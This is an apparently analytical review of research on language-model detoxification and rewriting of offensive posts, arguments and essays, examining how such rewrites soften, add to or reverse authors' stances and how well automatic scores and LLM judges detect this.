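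The Mix classifier labelled 69.56 per cent of GPT-5's Levantine versions negative, but only 49.20 per cent of its standard Arabic versions. So for at least 20 per cent of the posts, it labelled the Levantine version negative but not the standard Arabic one. Differences between the original posts can't explain this gap, because both sets of versions came from the same posts.

One explanation is that formal Arabic softens the message. El-Haj prints four posts with all their rewrites, and one of the posts says, roughly, "Eat shit, with my love". GPT-5's standard Arabic version is a polite disagreement, "With all due respect, I don't agree with you". Its dialect versions keep "with my love" but still sound annoyed, telling the other person that their behaviour is provocative and uncalled for.

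Another post says "Atheists are cattle, man". GPT-5's standard Arabic version opens with "I think" and says that "some atheists" lack logic in how they present these issues. Its Gulf Arabic version has neither hedge and says that atheists think superficially and always argue in circles. A model asked for standard Arabic may imitate the official letters and newspaper columns that normally use it, including their polite ways of disagreeing.

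But formal Arabic can still be openly dismissive, as in Gemini's standard version of the first post: "Don't waste your time on this nonsense, with my sincere appreciation."

The other explanation is that the classifiers mislabel the rewrites. They may have learned to treat insults as the main sign of negative sentiment and formal wording as a sign of neutral text. One post is the single word "Donkeys", and GPT-5's standard version is "people who lack the minimum of awareness and understanding". The rewrite is still contemptuous, but it contains no swear word or animal name for a classifier to detect.

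Human raters judged that GPT-5 had removed the offence about equally often in all four varieties, but the fall in dialect was only 2 to 7 points. If the loss of insults accounts for that fall, most of the fall in standard Arabic must come from something specific to the formal versions.

The fall also doesn't seem to be simply a result of the classifiers being unfamiliar with formal text. The MSA classifier should handle such text best, but it showed a 22-point fall for GPT-5's standard Arabic, between the other two classifiers' figures. For Gemini, it showed a fall of 15 points, compared with 19 for each of the others, so unfamiliarity may account for a few points there. All three classifiers could still tend to classify formal text as neutral, especially if they were trained on the same labelled examples.

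The dialect versions may also have changed more than their sentiment labels show. GPT-5's dialect versions of "Donkeys" describe the other people's behaviour as disappointing and either provocative or unacceptable. This adds a disappointment the author never expressed and arguably shifts the target from the people to their behaviour, but a classifier would probably label both the original and the rewrites negative. In this case, the standard Arabic version is closer to the original.

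Additions like this may partly explain why GPT-5's dialect versions stayed negative. Human raters found new content in 24 to 25 per cent of them, compared with 13 per cent of its standard Arabic versions. But additions are unlikely to be the main reason, because Gemini's dialect versions also mostly stayed negative, and its additions were only slightly more common in dialect than in standard Arabic.

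### What three readers judged

El-Haj asked three native speakers, from Saudi Arabia, Jordan and Egypt, to judge all eight versions of 300 posts. They didn't know that language models had written the texts. For each rewrite, they judged whether it removed the offence, whether it kept the main meaning and intent, and whether it added anything new.

The raters found that 86 to 93 per cent of the rewrites preserved the meaning, depending on the version, and that 12 to 25 per cent added new content. They agreed with one another fairly well on both questions.

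GPT-5's standard Arabic scored lowest on meaning, at 86 per cent, compared with about 92 per cent for each of its dialect versions. It also had the largest fall in negative sentiment, which supports the view that the formal register softened some messages. However, the gap in meaning scores is only about 16 of the 300 posts.

Gemini's standard Arabic rewrites, by contrast, scored highest of all on meaning, at nearly 93 per cent, even though the share classified as negative fell by 15 to 19 points. Gemini may have kept criticism that the classifiers missed, as its harsher examples suggest, or the raters may have accepted softened versions as having the same meaning. Softening seems the better explanation for at least part of GPT-5's fall in negativity, but the evidence for Gemini is unclear.

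El-Haj concludes that the rewrites largely preserve the author's claim, target, stance and intent. The ratings support this for the main claim, but they are weaker evidence about stance, because nobody asked the raters about it separately. The raters also answered only yes or no, so they couldn't record that a rewrite made the same criticism with less force.

A rough calculation shows that some posts lost their negative label even though raters thought the rewrite kept the meaning. Raters said that 13.75 per cent of GPT-5's standard Arabic versions lost the original meaning, while at least 23.21 per cent of all posts lost the negative label. Even if every rewrite that failed on meaning also lost the label, at least 9.5 per cent of posts lost the label but passed on meaning. The same calculation gives a minimum of about 12 per cent for Gemini's standard Arabic versions.

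This calculation assumes that the 300 posts represent the whole dataset, and they may not. El-Haj says the sample keeps the proportions of the ten source collections, but it contains exactly 30 posts from each, and the collections differ greatly in size.

Most of the rewrites probably keep the post author's position, because mild criticism is still criticism. But the models also had instructions to preserve sentiment, and El-Haj found that they often failed to do so in standard Arabic. El-Haj acknowledges that the standard Arabic versions substantially soften the tone, and warns that automatic detoxification can weaken the author's stance and sanitise legitimate political speech.

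El-Haj is less concerned about the added content, which generally seems to supplement the meaning without altering it. People whose posts are rewritten might disagree. For example, the person who called atheists cattle never said that they argue in circles, and might not want to defend that claim if someone replies to it.

### Arabic rewrites by people

El-Haj compared the results with MultiParaDetox-Ar, a set of 400 Arabic posts that people rewrote by hand. They changed about a third of the characters, while the models changed between 62 and 85 per cent. The human rewrites also had higher content similarity, at 0.957.

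The classifiers labelled only 10 to 11 per cent of the original posts negative, so the share had little room to fall. It fell by 1.2 to 2.4 points, or 11 to 24 per cent of its starting level. In points, this looks much better than the fall of 15 to 23 for the models' standard Arabic.

With the Mix classifier, the proportional fall was 23 per cent for the human rewrites, compared with 27 per cent for Gemini's standard Arabic versions, 32 per cent for GPT-5's, and 4 to 10 per cent for the models' dialect versions. The human rewrites therefore had a smaller fall in points than any of the models' versions, but a larger proportional fall than the dialect versions.

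The proportional figure is also uncertain because it depends on a net change of about five to ten posts. The low starting level is surprising, as both datasets draw on some of the same collections. Perhaps the people who assembled MultiParaDetox-Ar favoured posts that contained a swear word but were otherwise fairly neutral. A fair comparison would need people and models to rewrite the same posts.

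### How closely automatic scores follow people

Content similarity could still be useful if it generally matched human judgments of which rewrites keep the meaning. Protasov and colleagues tested this with 16,600 rewrites by 20 systems in nine languages, including Arabic. They compared each score's ranking of the rewrites with the ranking from human ratings.

The joint score from an earlier contest agreed least with human ratings in every language. One weakness was its fluency measure, which counted the letter sequences that a rewrite shared with a human-written version. In Arabic, English and three other languages, this measure had almost no relation to how fluent people found the text.

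Embedding similarity did better, and in Arabic and four other languages it beat the LLM judges on meaning. But even the best available score may be poor. Protasov and colleagues note that earlier research often found only weak correlations between automatic scores and human judgement. A score with a correlation of 0.3 with people's ratings, for example, would account for only about 9 per cent of the variation in them. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2025) notes that researchers have paid less attention to automatic scores for style transfer than to those for translation or summarisation.

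Even a high correlation with human ratings wouldn't show that a similarity score detects drift, because the score can match those ratings fairly well just by catching output that is nonsense or off topic. Older systems often made these mistakes. Newer models make them less often, so a larger share of their errors is likely to be changes of tone or emphasis.

One contest entry shows that rewrites can score well even when they lose criticism. The system in *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* came first in Hebrew on the automatic joint score. Its developers then read 150 rewrites in each language and found that, in Hebrew, models often removed political criticism that wasn't offensive or left implicit hostility in place. They partly blame the test data, which mixed insults with ordinary political disapproval.

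### What an entailment test adds

An entailment test, which checks whether one text follows from another, can find some changes that similarity scores miss. Inoshita (2026), in *Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control*, applied both measures to the same rewrites. GPT-4.1-mini rewrote 800 English news texts in calmer language, once as a single neutral sentence and once with an extra sentence of background. The softening was deliberate, so it doesn't count as drift, but the results show what each measure detects.

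| Measure | Neutral sentence | Neutral sentence plus background |
|---|---|---|
| Content similarity | 0.846 | 0.827 |
| Rewrite follows from the original | 95.1% | 27.8% |
| Neither follows nor contradicts | 3.0% | 68.6% |
| Rewrite contradicts the original | 1.9% | 3.6% |

The extra sentence hardly changed the similarity score, but it cut the share of rewrites that followed from the original by more than two-thirds. An entailment test could therefore help find additions like those in the Arabic rewrites. It should also flag a rewrite that turns criticism into praise, since the rewrite contradicts the original.

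But the test didn't detect the softening. The average anger score in the news texts fell by about 29 per cent, from 0.34 to 0.24, yet nearly all the single-sentence rewrites passed. Inoshita tested whether the rewrite followed from the original, but not the reverse, so rewrites that made weaker claims could pass.

Inoshita also found almost no correlation between how much a rewrite reduced emotional intensity and how similar it was to the original, and takes this as evidence that a system can reduce emotion without losing meaning. But the result would look the same if the similarity score didn't measure emotion, and no human readers checked the rewrites.

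The emotion classifier's average score for joy rose from 0.37 to between 0.42 and 0.45, even though the model had only been making the news calmer. Inoshita explains that the classifier's six emotion scores must add up to 1, so when anger falls, another score has to rise, and this classifier matches neutral wording most closely with joy. The Arabic sentiment classifiers have a neutral label, which should make this error less likely.

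## Changing only the offensive words, or the whole sentence

The people who rewrote Arabic posts by hand changed about a third of the characters, while the language models changed well over half. One way to reduce drift is to make a model edit as lightly as those people did. A model allowed to replace only the offensive words has fewer chances to hedge a claim or turn a complaint into a suggestion. But an insult can still offend without its swear word, so a light edit may not remove the offence.

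An experiment published in July 2026 compared the two approaches in English. The researchers collected 30 offensive messages themselves and took another 30 from HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts in which annotators had marked the harmful words. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, rewrote each message twice. For the local edit, the researchers listed the harmful words in the prompt and told the model to rewrite only those. For the free rewrite, they asked for a "respectful and appropriate" sentence that kept the original meaning as much as possible.

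Then 31 people each compared all 60 pairs. They didn't know which prompt had produced which version, and chose the one that was "more appropriate as a detoxified version" of the message. Free rewriting won for 39 of the 60 messages and local editing for 15, with six undecided.

| Messages | Free rewrite won | Local edit won |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled strong | 13 | 14 |
| Labelled mild | 26 | 1 |
| All | 39 | 15 |

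Free rewriting leads only because it does better on the mild messages. This is surprising, since a mild message has less to remove, so changing only the offensive words should work well. Perhaps mild criticism is easy to rephrase politely in a new sentence, which makes a clumsy word swap look worse, while a free rewrite of a fierce accusation tends to lose the accusation.

The gap between strong and mild is far too large to be chance, but it's hard to say what caused it. For the HateXplain posts, "strong" means the dataset labels the post as hate speech, and "mild" means it labels the post as merely offensive. The researchers sorted the other messages themselves, and nobody checked whether the two groups really differ in severity. The prompts also differ in more than one way, because only the local prompt listed the harmful words and only the free prompt asked for respect. One small model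 wrote one version of each kind, so another model or wording might give a different result.

### Where each kind of rewrite fails

After each choice, people picked their main reason from a list. When they chose the local edit, 41.7 per cent of the time their reason was avoiding over-modification, meaning that the free rewrite had changed or softened the message more than necessary. People who chose free rewrites mostly said that the local edit was still offensive or that the free rewrite removed the offence better.

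A local edit can leave the offence in place. One such edit removed the swear word from "You're a fucking waste of space" and left "You're a waste of space", which is still an insult. People preferred the free version, "You don't seem to be contributing much right now", by 25 votes to 4. It is more polite, but it only says that the person isn't doing much at the moment, whereas the author called them worthless.

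Free rewriting lost to local editing by 23 votes to 8 on a message that called someone a liar and a fraud. The free version mentioned a possible misunderstanding and suggested clarifying the situation, an offer the original writer never made. The local edit said "You're not being entirely honest" and that some people might doubt the person's authenticity. It kept the accusation but hedged it heavily, so it also departed from the original meaning. When most of a message is insult, a local edit has to replace most of it.

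Local editing can also reverse the author's stance, as when the model replaced "dumb" with "thoughtful" in "That was a dumb comment—think before you speak". People preferred the free version, "Next time, consider your words more carefully", by 26 votes to 4. The instruction to change only the marked word probably contributed to the error, because the model had to find an inoffensive adjective for "comment", and many natural choices are compliments.

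The same thing happened in Chinese. In *AEGIS* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a detector marks the harmful words, rates their intensity and passes them to a small language model. The system changed "Disabled people are a burden to society" to "Disabled people are a part of society". A platform may well prefer the second sentence, but the person who wrote the first would be endorsing a view they had just attacked. Park and colleagues present this as an example of the system working as intended, but warn that it may not always preserve ideological content.

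Their own test of guidance gave mixed results. Telling the model which words were harmful raised an LLM judge's rating for preserving meaning from 1.87 to 3.00 out of 5. The judge rated the guided rewrites slightly lower than the unguided ones for removing offence, 4.00 against 4.37, but they were less toxic on an automatic measure, scoring 0.35 against 0.84.

A live system would also have to find the harmful words itself, whereas the researchers in the English comparison supplied them. If it changes only the words it detects, any it misses stay in the text. The detector that Park and colleagues tested scored about 78 out of 100 at finding offensive words in English, 72 in Chinese and 69 in Korean, on a measure that penalises both missed words and false alarms.

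Deleting the offensive words avoids turning "dumb" into "thoughtful", but it often leaves a broken or empty sentence. Alimova, Monogov and colleagues (2026), in *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages*, asked native speakers of Tatar, a Turkic language of Russia, to make 701 texts inoffensive with as few changes as possible. The speakers reworded 607 texts, deleted words from only 60, and did both in 34. Their versions still stayed very close to the originals, with a content similarity of 0.95. A careful local edit therefore usually means choosing new words, which the editor can do well only by knowing what the author was criticising.

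Deleting offensive words can beat a strong language model on the standard joint score. On one of two Tatar test sets, a program that deleted words from a fixed list scored 0.579, against 0.539 for GPT-5 and 0.562 for Claude Opus 4.6. It removed less offence than either model but stayed much closer to the original. On the other test set, both models beat it. Human rewrites scored above 0.82 on both test sets.

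### The choice of weight decides the winner

The researchers in the English comparison also scored the 30 pairs from HateXplain automatically, using a weighted average:

$$Q = \lambda \times \text{toxicity reduction} + (1-\lambda) \times \text{similarity}$$

Toxicity reduction is how far the rewrite lowers the score from Perspective, Google's tool for rating offensive text. Similarity is the BERTScore, which compares embeddings of the words in the original and the rewrite. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much toxicity reduction counts relative to similarity.

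Local edits averaged 0.424 on toxicity reduction and 0.911 on similarity, and free rewrites averaged 0.527 and 0.862. The two methods tie when

$$0.424\lambda + 0.911(1-\lambda) = 0.527\lambda + 0.862(1-\lambda),$$

which simplifies to $0.049(1-\lambda) = 0.103\lambda$, so λ is 0.049 / 0.152, or about 0.32. Below that value local editing has the higher average, and above it free rewriting does. The number of pairs each method wins changes in the same way.

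| λ | Average Q, local edits | Average Q, free rewrites | Pairs won by local edits | Pairs won by free rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.911 | 0.862 | 26 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 0.814 | 0.795 | 21 | 9 |
| 0.4 | 0.716 | 0.728 | 13 | 17 |
| 0.6 | 0.619 | 0.661 | 9 | 21 |
| 1 | 0.424 | 0.527 | 7 | 23 |

The rewrites are the same in every row, so a developer can make local editing look better by choosing λ = 0.2, or free rewriting by choosing 0.6. The right weight depends on how much offence a platform will accept to keep what people wrote, which can't be determined from the data.

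The researchers then ran five small models, including Qwen2.5-7B, on 300 HateXplain posts. Applying the same calculation to each model's averages, the two methods tie when toxicity reduction has a weight between 0.22 and 0.27, depending on the model. Above that range, free rewriting scores higher for all five.

The score would not detect a reversal like "That was a thoughtful comment" at any value of λ, because that sentence should do well on both parts of the formula.

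### LLM judges and the strong messages

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini judged the same 60 pairs as the people did. The researchers showed them each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the choice changed with the order. The two models chose the free rewrite for 42 and 46 of the messages, close to the 39 for people.

But the models often chose the free rewrite for different messages than people did. On messages where both people and the model reached a decision, GPT-4o agreed with people 67 per cent of the time and GPT-4o-mini 69 per cent. A judge that always picked the free rewrite would have matched people on 39 of their 54 decisions, or 72 per cent. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.07 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for GPT-4o-mini.

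Among people's decisions, the local edit won 52 per cent of the strong messages and 4 per cent of the mild ones. Neither judge reproduced this difference, and both agreed with people less often on the strong messages. The weighted score did not show it either. With λ at 0.6, the share of posts won by local edits differed by at most 8 percentage points between hate speech and merely offensive posts for any of the five models.

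These judges are old models, and newer ones may do better. The judges could also have been right where people were wrong, since the question let each person decide how much the author's view should count.

A different grading method can also change which system wins a contest. The system in *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* ranked first in several languages on the automatic score, but fell to third when the organisers regraded the entries with a language model trained on human preferences.

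### Instructions that ask for drift

A request for a "respectful" rewrite calls for more changes than a request to remove insults. An author can express contempt without swearing, and a model told to be respectful may remove that contempt too. Some prompts ask for much larger changes.

Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026), in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, told a model to use "positive and inclusive language" and to focus on "growth and potential rather than criticism", and gave it three examples to imitate. Students who "are lazy and don't want to work" become students who "may benefit from additional motivation and support". A man who is "weak" becomes one who is "building his resilience", and an idea that "is dumb and won't work" becomes one that "might need some refinement". The last rewrite implies that the idea already works and could work better, which is nearly the opposite of the original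 meaning.

This prompt is for a model that cleans up its own output, so the rewriting doesn't change any person's opinion. The model checks its text as it writes and rewrites anything it finds offensive. It is then trained on pairs of original and rewritten text to prefer the rewrites. For that purpose, replacing a slur or stereotype with something kinder is reasonable. But if a platform used the same prompt on its users' complaints, it would make them overly polite by design.

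*Detoxification for LLM* (2026), a paper on rewriting training data, accepts a similar loss, acknowledging that stronger detoxification can weaken sarcasm and emotional intensity. For news, Inoshita told the model to reduce "emotional intensity while preserving all facts", which treats emotion as separate from content.

*Text Detoxification* does the opposite and tells the model to preserve "the original viewpoint and emotional tone". But it also tells the model to remove "politically sensitive material" and impolite expressions, and removing these may remove the viewpoint and the tone. One version of the prompt includes examples, which don't always follow the instruction to preserve them. In one, the original writer says that the Catholic Church is more welcoming to an unrepentant rapist than to a married gay person. The rewrite, "The church is full of unrighteous people", is still hostile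 to the church but omits the complaint about how it treats gay people.

Asking a model to keep the author's view doesn't guarantee that it will. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) describes a test in which one language model was told to change the level of formality of another model's advice while keeping the verdict and stance. The researchers had sorted the advice into types such as "Stoic", "Healer" and "Doomer". Across 15,705 rewrites, only 36.5 per cent stayed in the same type. "Stoic" advice became "Healer" advice in 38 per cent of cases, and so did 34 per cent of "Doomer" advice. The median length also more than doubled, from 51 to 116 words. The test used advice rather than offensive text. Inconsistent sorting may explain some of the changes in type, but seems unlikely to explain so many.

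Developers can also set the balance between inoffensiveness and similarity during training. *Text Detoxification* used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several rewrites and learns from the ones that score best. The score counted inoffensiveness five times as heavily as similarity, roughly equivalent to λ = 0.83 in the formula above. Raising the weight on inoffensiveness from one to five increased the share of inoffensive rewrites from 92.9 to 96.0 per cent and lowered similarity from 0.845 to 0.824. Researchers have used the same kind of training to make arguments more appropriate, a task that directly requires changing the tone.

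### Rejecting rewrites before ranking them

A very clean rewrite can get a high weighted average score even if it loses some of the original meaning. *AMEND* (Wang, 2026) tries to prevent this by setting minimum scores for meaning and fluency. It prompts one language model to play three roles. A "minimal editor" changes only the offensive words, a "tone rewriter" makes hostile language firm but civil, and a "semantic paraphraser" may restructure the sentence but must keep its facts, negations and requests.

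The same model then grades each candidate from 0 to 1 on toxicity ($T$), meaning ($S$) and fluency ($F$), in separate steps and without being told which role wrote it. AMEND rejects any candidate that scores below 0.72 on meaning or 0.70 on fluency. It ranks the others by

$$U = 0.55(1-T) + 0.30S + 0.15F.$$

In an invented example, two candidate rewrites both have a fluency of 0.95. The first has a toxicity of only 0.02 but scores 0.50 on preserving meaning. The second is harsher, with a toxicity of 0.25, but scores 0.90 on meaning. The first has the higher weighted total, 0.832 to 0.825, but AMEND rejects it because its meaning score is below the 0.72 threshold, and chooses the second.

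If every candidate fails, AMEND accepts none of them, so it can decline messages that have no acceptable polite version. A later version, AMEND Lite, adds one repair round, using only the minimal editor, if offensive words remain. It keeps the repair only if the repair passes the thresholds and removes some of the remaining offence.

Wang tested AMEND on English sentences from ParaDetox, using a model with about four billion parameters. In the first round, AMEND selected the minimal editor's version 56.9 per cent of the time, the tone rewriter's 35.9 per cent and the paraphraser's 7.2 per cent. Used alone, the minimal editor stayed closest to the original but removed all the listed offensive words from 59 per cent of the sentences, compared with 75 per cent for the tone rewriter. Selecting from all three versions raised the share to 80 per cent.

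Choosing among the three roles in a single round gave a joint score of 0.589 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.539 for the best single role. In a separate test on 100 new sentences, AMEND Lite scored 0.660, while an earlier version that allowed up to three full rounds scored 0.611. AMEND Lite also made 28 per cent fewer requests to the model. In the earlier version, extra rounds added only 0.006 to the single-round score.

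These results support offering a choice of rewrites, but they provide little evidence about the minimum-score thresholds. Wang didn't rank the same candidates with and without the thresholds, so the gain could come entirely from having three candidates to choose from. The joint score also has the usual weakness that replacing "dumb" with "thoughtful" would lower it very little, because it is based on a list of offensive words and the number of words the rewrite shares with a human version.

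Whether AMEND detects a reversal therefore depends on the small model that grades meaning. That model is instructed to check negation and the author's intent, which is more than an embedding score does. But no human judges read the results, and Wang doesn't report how often the model detects a rewrite that reverses the original stance.

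## Rewriting arguments, with and without a request for a more appropriate tone

A rewriting model has more to preserve in an argument than in a one-line insult, because an argument usually has a position and some reasons for it. *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback* (Ziegenbein, Skitalinskaya and colleagues, 2024) was the first attempt to rewrite inappropriate arguments automatically. Its model could add and delete whole sentences, because an argument may be inappropriate in what it claims as well as in its wording.

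"Inappropriate" covers more than "offensive" here. An argument also counts as inappropriate if its emotions are too intense for readers to think critically, its author isn't open to other people's arguments, its meaning is unclear, or it has severe spelling mistakes. "There is nothing to debate, the death penalty is wrong" insults no one, but it may still be inappropriate because its author seems closed to other arguments. The obvious repair is to make the author sound less certain, so asking for a more appropriate argument partly means asking for a softer stance.

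### How the reward works

Nobody had a collection of inappropriate arguments paired with good rewrites, so Ziegenbein and colleagues used reinforcement learning. They began with a version of LLaMA, a Meta model with about seven billion parameters, and told it to make each argument more appropriate with "only minimal changes". Training then repeated these steps:

1. The model rewrites one of about 35,500 arguments that a classifier had labelled inappropriate.
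2. A classifier trained on people's judgements scores the rewrite for appropriateness, from 0 to 1.
3. BERTScore measures the rewrite's similarity to the original, also from 0 to 1.
4. The program takes a weighted average of the two scores and subtracts a penalty if the model has moved far from the way it wrote before training.
5. The model adjusts so that words which led to a higher reward than expected become more likely.

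In symbols, the reward for turning an argument $x$ into a rewrite $y$ is

$$R = w \times \text{appropriateness} + (1-w) \times \text{similarity} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

The fraction compares how likely the trained model and the starting model are to write $y$. If training has made $y$ much more likely, the logarithm is large and the reward falls. The number β, about 0.002, sets the strength of this penalty. The penalty keeps the trained model close to the starting model, so only the similarity score keeps the rewrite close to what the author wrote. No part of the reward checks whether the rewrite preserves the author's stance, and changing "not" to "is" in a long argument should lower the similarity score very little.

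Ziegenbein and colleagues trained four versions, with $w$ at 1, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. (Their formula attaches these numbers to similarity, but the names and results of the four versions make sense only if they are weights on appropriateness.)

Small changes in the weight on appropriateness can have large effects. Suppose a cautious rewrite scores 0.45 on appropriateness and 0.80 on similarity, while a bold one scores 0.90 and 0.30. With a weight of 0.4, the cautious rewrite scores 0.66 overall and the bold one 0.54. With a weight of 0.6, the cautious rewrite scores 0.59 and the bold one 0.66. If many arguments present this choice, a model trained with the second weight will learn to choose the bold rewrite nearly every time. These scores are invented, but the real results changed just as sharply.

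### What happened as the weights changed

The table compares the four versions with the starting model, which had only the prompt, and with five freelancers who together rewrote 225 arguments. An exact copy scores 1 on "Wording kept". People rated appropriateness and meaning from 1 to 5. They also compared rewrites in pairs, and these comparisons gave the average rank among the six versions.

| Version | Classifier says appropriate (%) | Wording kept | Appropriateness, rated by people | Meaning kept, rated by people | Average rank (1 is best) |
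|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 62.1 | 0.39 | 3.22 | 4.17 | 4.32 |
| Appropriateness only | 96.0 | 0.05 | 3.77 | 2.65 | 1.89 |
| Weight 0.6 | 93.3 | 0.11 | 3.50 | 2.96 | 2.43 |
| Weight 0.5 | 82.7 | 0.30 | 3.15 | 3.38 | 4.01 |
| Weight 0.4 | 37.3 | 0.73 | 2.70 | 4.75 | 5.15 |
| Freelancers | 77.3 | 0.18 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3.18 |

Raising the weight from 0.4 to 0.6 increased the share of rewrites that the classifier accepted from 37 to 93 per cent, and the model replaced nearly all of the author's wording instead of keeping most of it.

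People liked the most heavily rewritten version best, which came from the model trained only on appropriateness. They ranked it first for 44.9 per cent of the arguments, compared with 19.6 per cent for the freelancers' rewrites, although it had the lowest rating for keeping the meaning. The version with the highest rating for keeping the meaning was ranked last overall.

The study's instructions probably contributed to this result. People had to act as the moderator of a debate and choose the rewrite "better suited for a debate", although the instructions also listed keeping the meaning as a feature of a good rewrite. Fluency may have mattered too. The six versions have the same order on rated fluency as on rated appropriateness, so we can't tell from the rankings how much each quality influenced people's choices. Agreement between raters was modest, with a correlation of 0.31.

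Ziegenbein and colleagues acknowledge that they asked only readers, and that the original authors might disagree. They defend this choice by arguing that readers are the ones inappropriate content may harm. That is a reasonable priority for moderation, but a platform can't use the rankings to judge whether a rewrite represents its author fairly.

The freelancers also made heavy changes. They kept less of the wording than the prompted model did, and people rated their rewrites lower for preserving meaning. The native speakers who rewrote Arabic and Tatar posts by hand made much lighter changes, but they were removing offence, while the freelancers had to make arguments fit for debate. How much a text changes seems to depend as much on the goal of the rewriting as on whether a person or a model does it.

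### Changed positions and short insults

The raters volunteered about 2,000 comments, and Ziegenbein and colleagues read those about the top-ranked version. Most of the comments they read were positive, but some raters complained that a rewrite had reversed or neutralised the author's stance. The model had sometimes done this by changing a single word, and sometimes by adding counterarguments and concluding that all points of view deserve consideration.

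Ziegenbein and colleagues call these changes of stance rare, but nobody had asked the raters to check for them, so voluntary comments could easily have missed many. The paper also prints all the model rewrites of five arguments it describes as randomly selected, and changes of stance are common among them.

One author wants "some dumb Texan", evidently George W. Bush, and Tony Blair tried for war crimes and executed or imprisoned. The top-ranked version names neither man. It calls for justice in each case, "as happened with the German and British leaders", which implies that Blair has already faced justice. Another author opposes abortion even after rape. The version with a weight of 0.6 takes the opposite position, that every woman has the right to decide for herself. A third author argues that television is better than books because it carries live news. In the version with the same weight,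 this becomes an argument that computers are better than televisions.

The top-ranked version clearly keeps the author's position in only one of the five examples, the one about television. The prompted model keeps it in all four examples where the original position is clear. The fifth original, about banning water bottles, seems to have "will" where its author meant "won't". Five arguments are too few to estimate a rate, but they make it unlikely that changed positions were rare in the versions that put appropriateness first.

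Short arguments were a particular problem. When the insult is the main point of the argument, keeping the words lowers the appropriateness score, and replacing them lowers the similarity score. Once the model no longer preserves similarity, it can still score highly by writing something new that sounds thoughtful and open-minded, regardless of what the author believed.

The training gave the model no way to decline such a message. Ziegenbein and colleagues suggest removing a sentence that is only an insult unrelated to the topic. *Polite with AI*, an article from L3S, the German research centre where some of the team work, also suggests removing very short or highly inappropriate arguments. It raises the question of whether a platform may rephrase people's words without their consent.

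### Revision without a request for a softer tone

All of these models were instructed to make the text more appropriate, so their results can't show whether that instruction or rewriting itself caused the drift. A fairer test would be to have a model revise ordinary text without any instruction about tone.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, March 2026) compared student and LLM revisions of 86 student essays for or against self-driving cars. The students wrote the essays in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and revised them after an expert gave feedback. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku received the first drafts and the expert's feedback, and the most general prompt told them only to revise the essay.

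Abdulhai and colleagues counted emotional words with the NRC Emotion Lexicon, a list that links English words to positive or negative sentiment and to eight emotions. The students' own revisions typically changed the density of each category by less than 5 per cent. The models' general revisions raised the density of positive words by 37 to 54 per cent, of negative words by 24 to 38 per cent, and of words linked to trust by 17 to 53 per cent.

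Unlike some detoxification prompts, none of these asked for positive language. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the models recast arguments in more optimistic terms. The increase in positive words fits this conclusion, but negative words also increased, so the counts alone mainly suggest a more emotional vocabulary.

Individual edits give better evidence of drift. One student who supported self-driving cars began with arguments against them, including that they don't prevent all accidents, would take profit from other industries and can't handle every decision. GPT-5 mini removed these arguments and left only an admission that the technology is "imperfect" and needs development and regulation. The text still supported self-driving cars, but it lost most of its balance.

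Another student concluded that "perhaps America is not ready" because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Instructed to revise for grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that the *drawbacks* do not outweigh the *benefits*, and that America is therefore not ready. This revision reverses the student's reason, drops the "perhaps", and no longer makes sense as an argument. An offence classifier would not flag either version.

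Models also cut pronouns by 40 to 60 per cent in general revisions, as they replaced personal experience with impersonal statements. In a complaint, personal experience is often the evidence. A criticism of a bus timetable loses support if "I've been late for work all week" becomes "Delays may affect commuters".

### How often did the conclusions change?

Abdulhai and colleagues write that models frequently changed the essays' conclusions, but they support this with examples and embeddings rather than a count. They plotted each essay's embedding before and after revision. Students' revisions moved the essays short distances in many directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction. This is good evidence that the models made the essays more alike, but weaker evidence that they changed the conclusions, because embeddings track stance poorly.

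The size of the shift also depended heavily on the instructions. With one set of embeddings, a grammar-only revision without the expert's feedback gave shifts of 0.010 to 0.013. Adding the feedback roughly tripled the shift for GPT-5 mini and Gemini. The feedback often asked for changes to claims and evidence, so some of the extra shift was what the expert wanted.

Another prompt, which Abdulhai and colleagues call "minimal", told the models to "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which asks for a complete rewrite. The large shifts it produced don't show that models can't make light edits, especially since the grammar-only revisions without feedback changed so little.

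The only count of stances comes from a separate experiment in which 100 people each wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly assigned 45 people to write alone and 55 to write with optional help from GPT-4o mini. They then split the second group by how much text the model had supplied, and counted 27 people as heavy users. GPT-4o classified each essay as for, against or neutral.

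The share of neutral essays was 68.9 per cent higher among heavy users than among people who wrote alone. This is a relative increase, so if 30 per cent of the unaided essays had been neutral, about 51 per cent of the heavy users' would have been. Heavy users also found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as the people who wrote alone.

The comparison isn't randomised, because people chose how heavily to use the model. Someone with no firm opinion about money and happiness may be more willing to let a model write the essay, and would probably have written a neutral one anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access to the model with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem. The experiment also can't show how often a model removes a position already on the page, because it tested writing with a model, where the person may never have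 put a clear position into words.

### A smaller shift, in the other direction

*CLEAR* also used the self-driving-car essays, but found that sentiment scores fell more often than they rose. Its researchers gave the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 an argument and three example revisions, and told it to "improve" the argument. They analysed three successive drafts of each car essay along with 402 other student essays and 89 very short English arguments.

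They counted a change as negative if the sentiment score fell by more than 20 per cent of its original value, positive if it rose by more than 20 per cent, and neutral otherwise. The paper reports 335 negative, 203 neutral and 211 positive changes, and gives the shares as 46.16, 26.40 and 27.44 per cent. The counts and percentages don't match. The percentages would be right if there were 355 negative changes, but the reported counts add up to 749, the number of English texts, so the percentages are more likely to be wrong. The correct shares would then be 44.7, 27.1 and 28.2 per cent, with negative changes the largest group either way.

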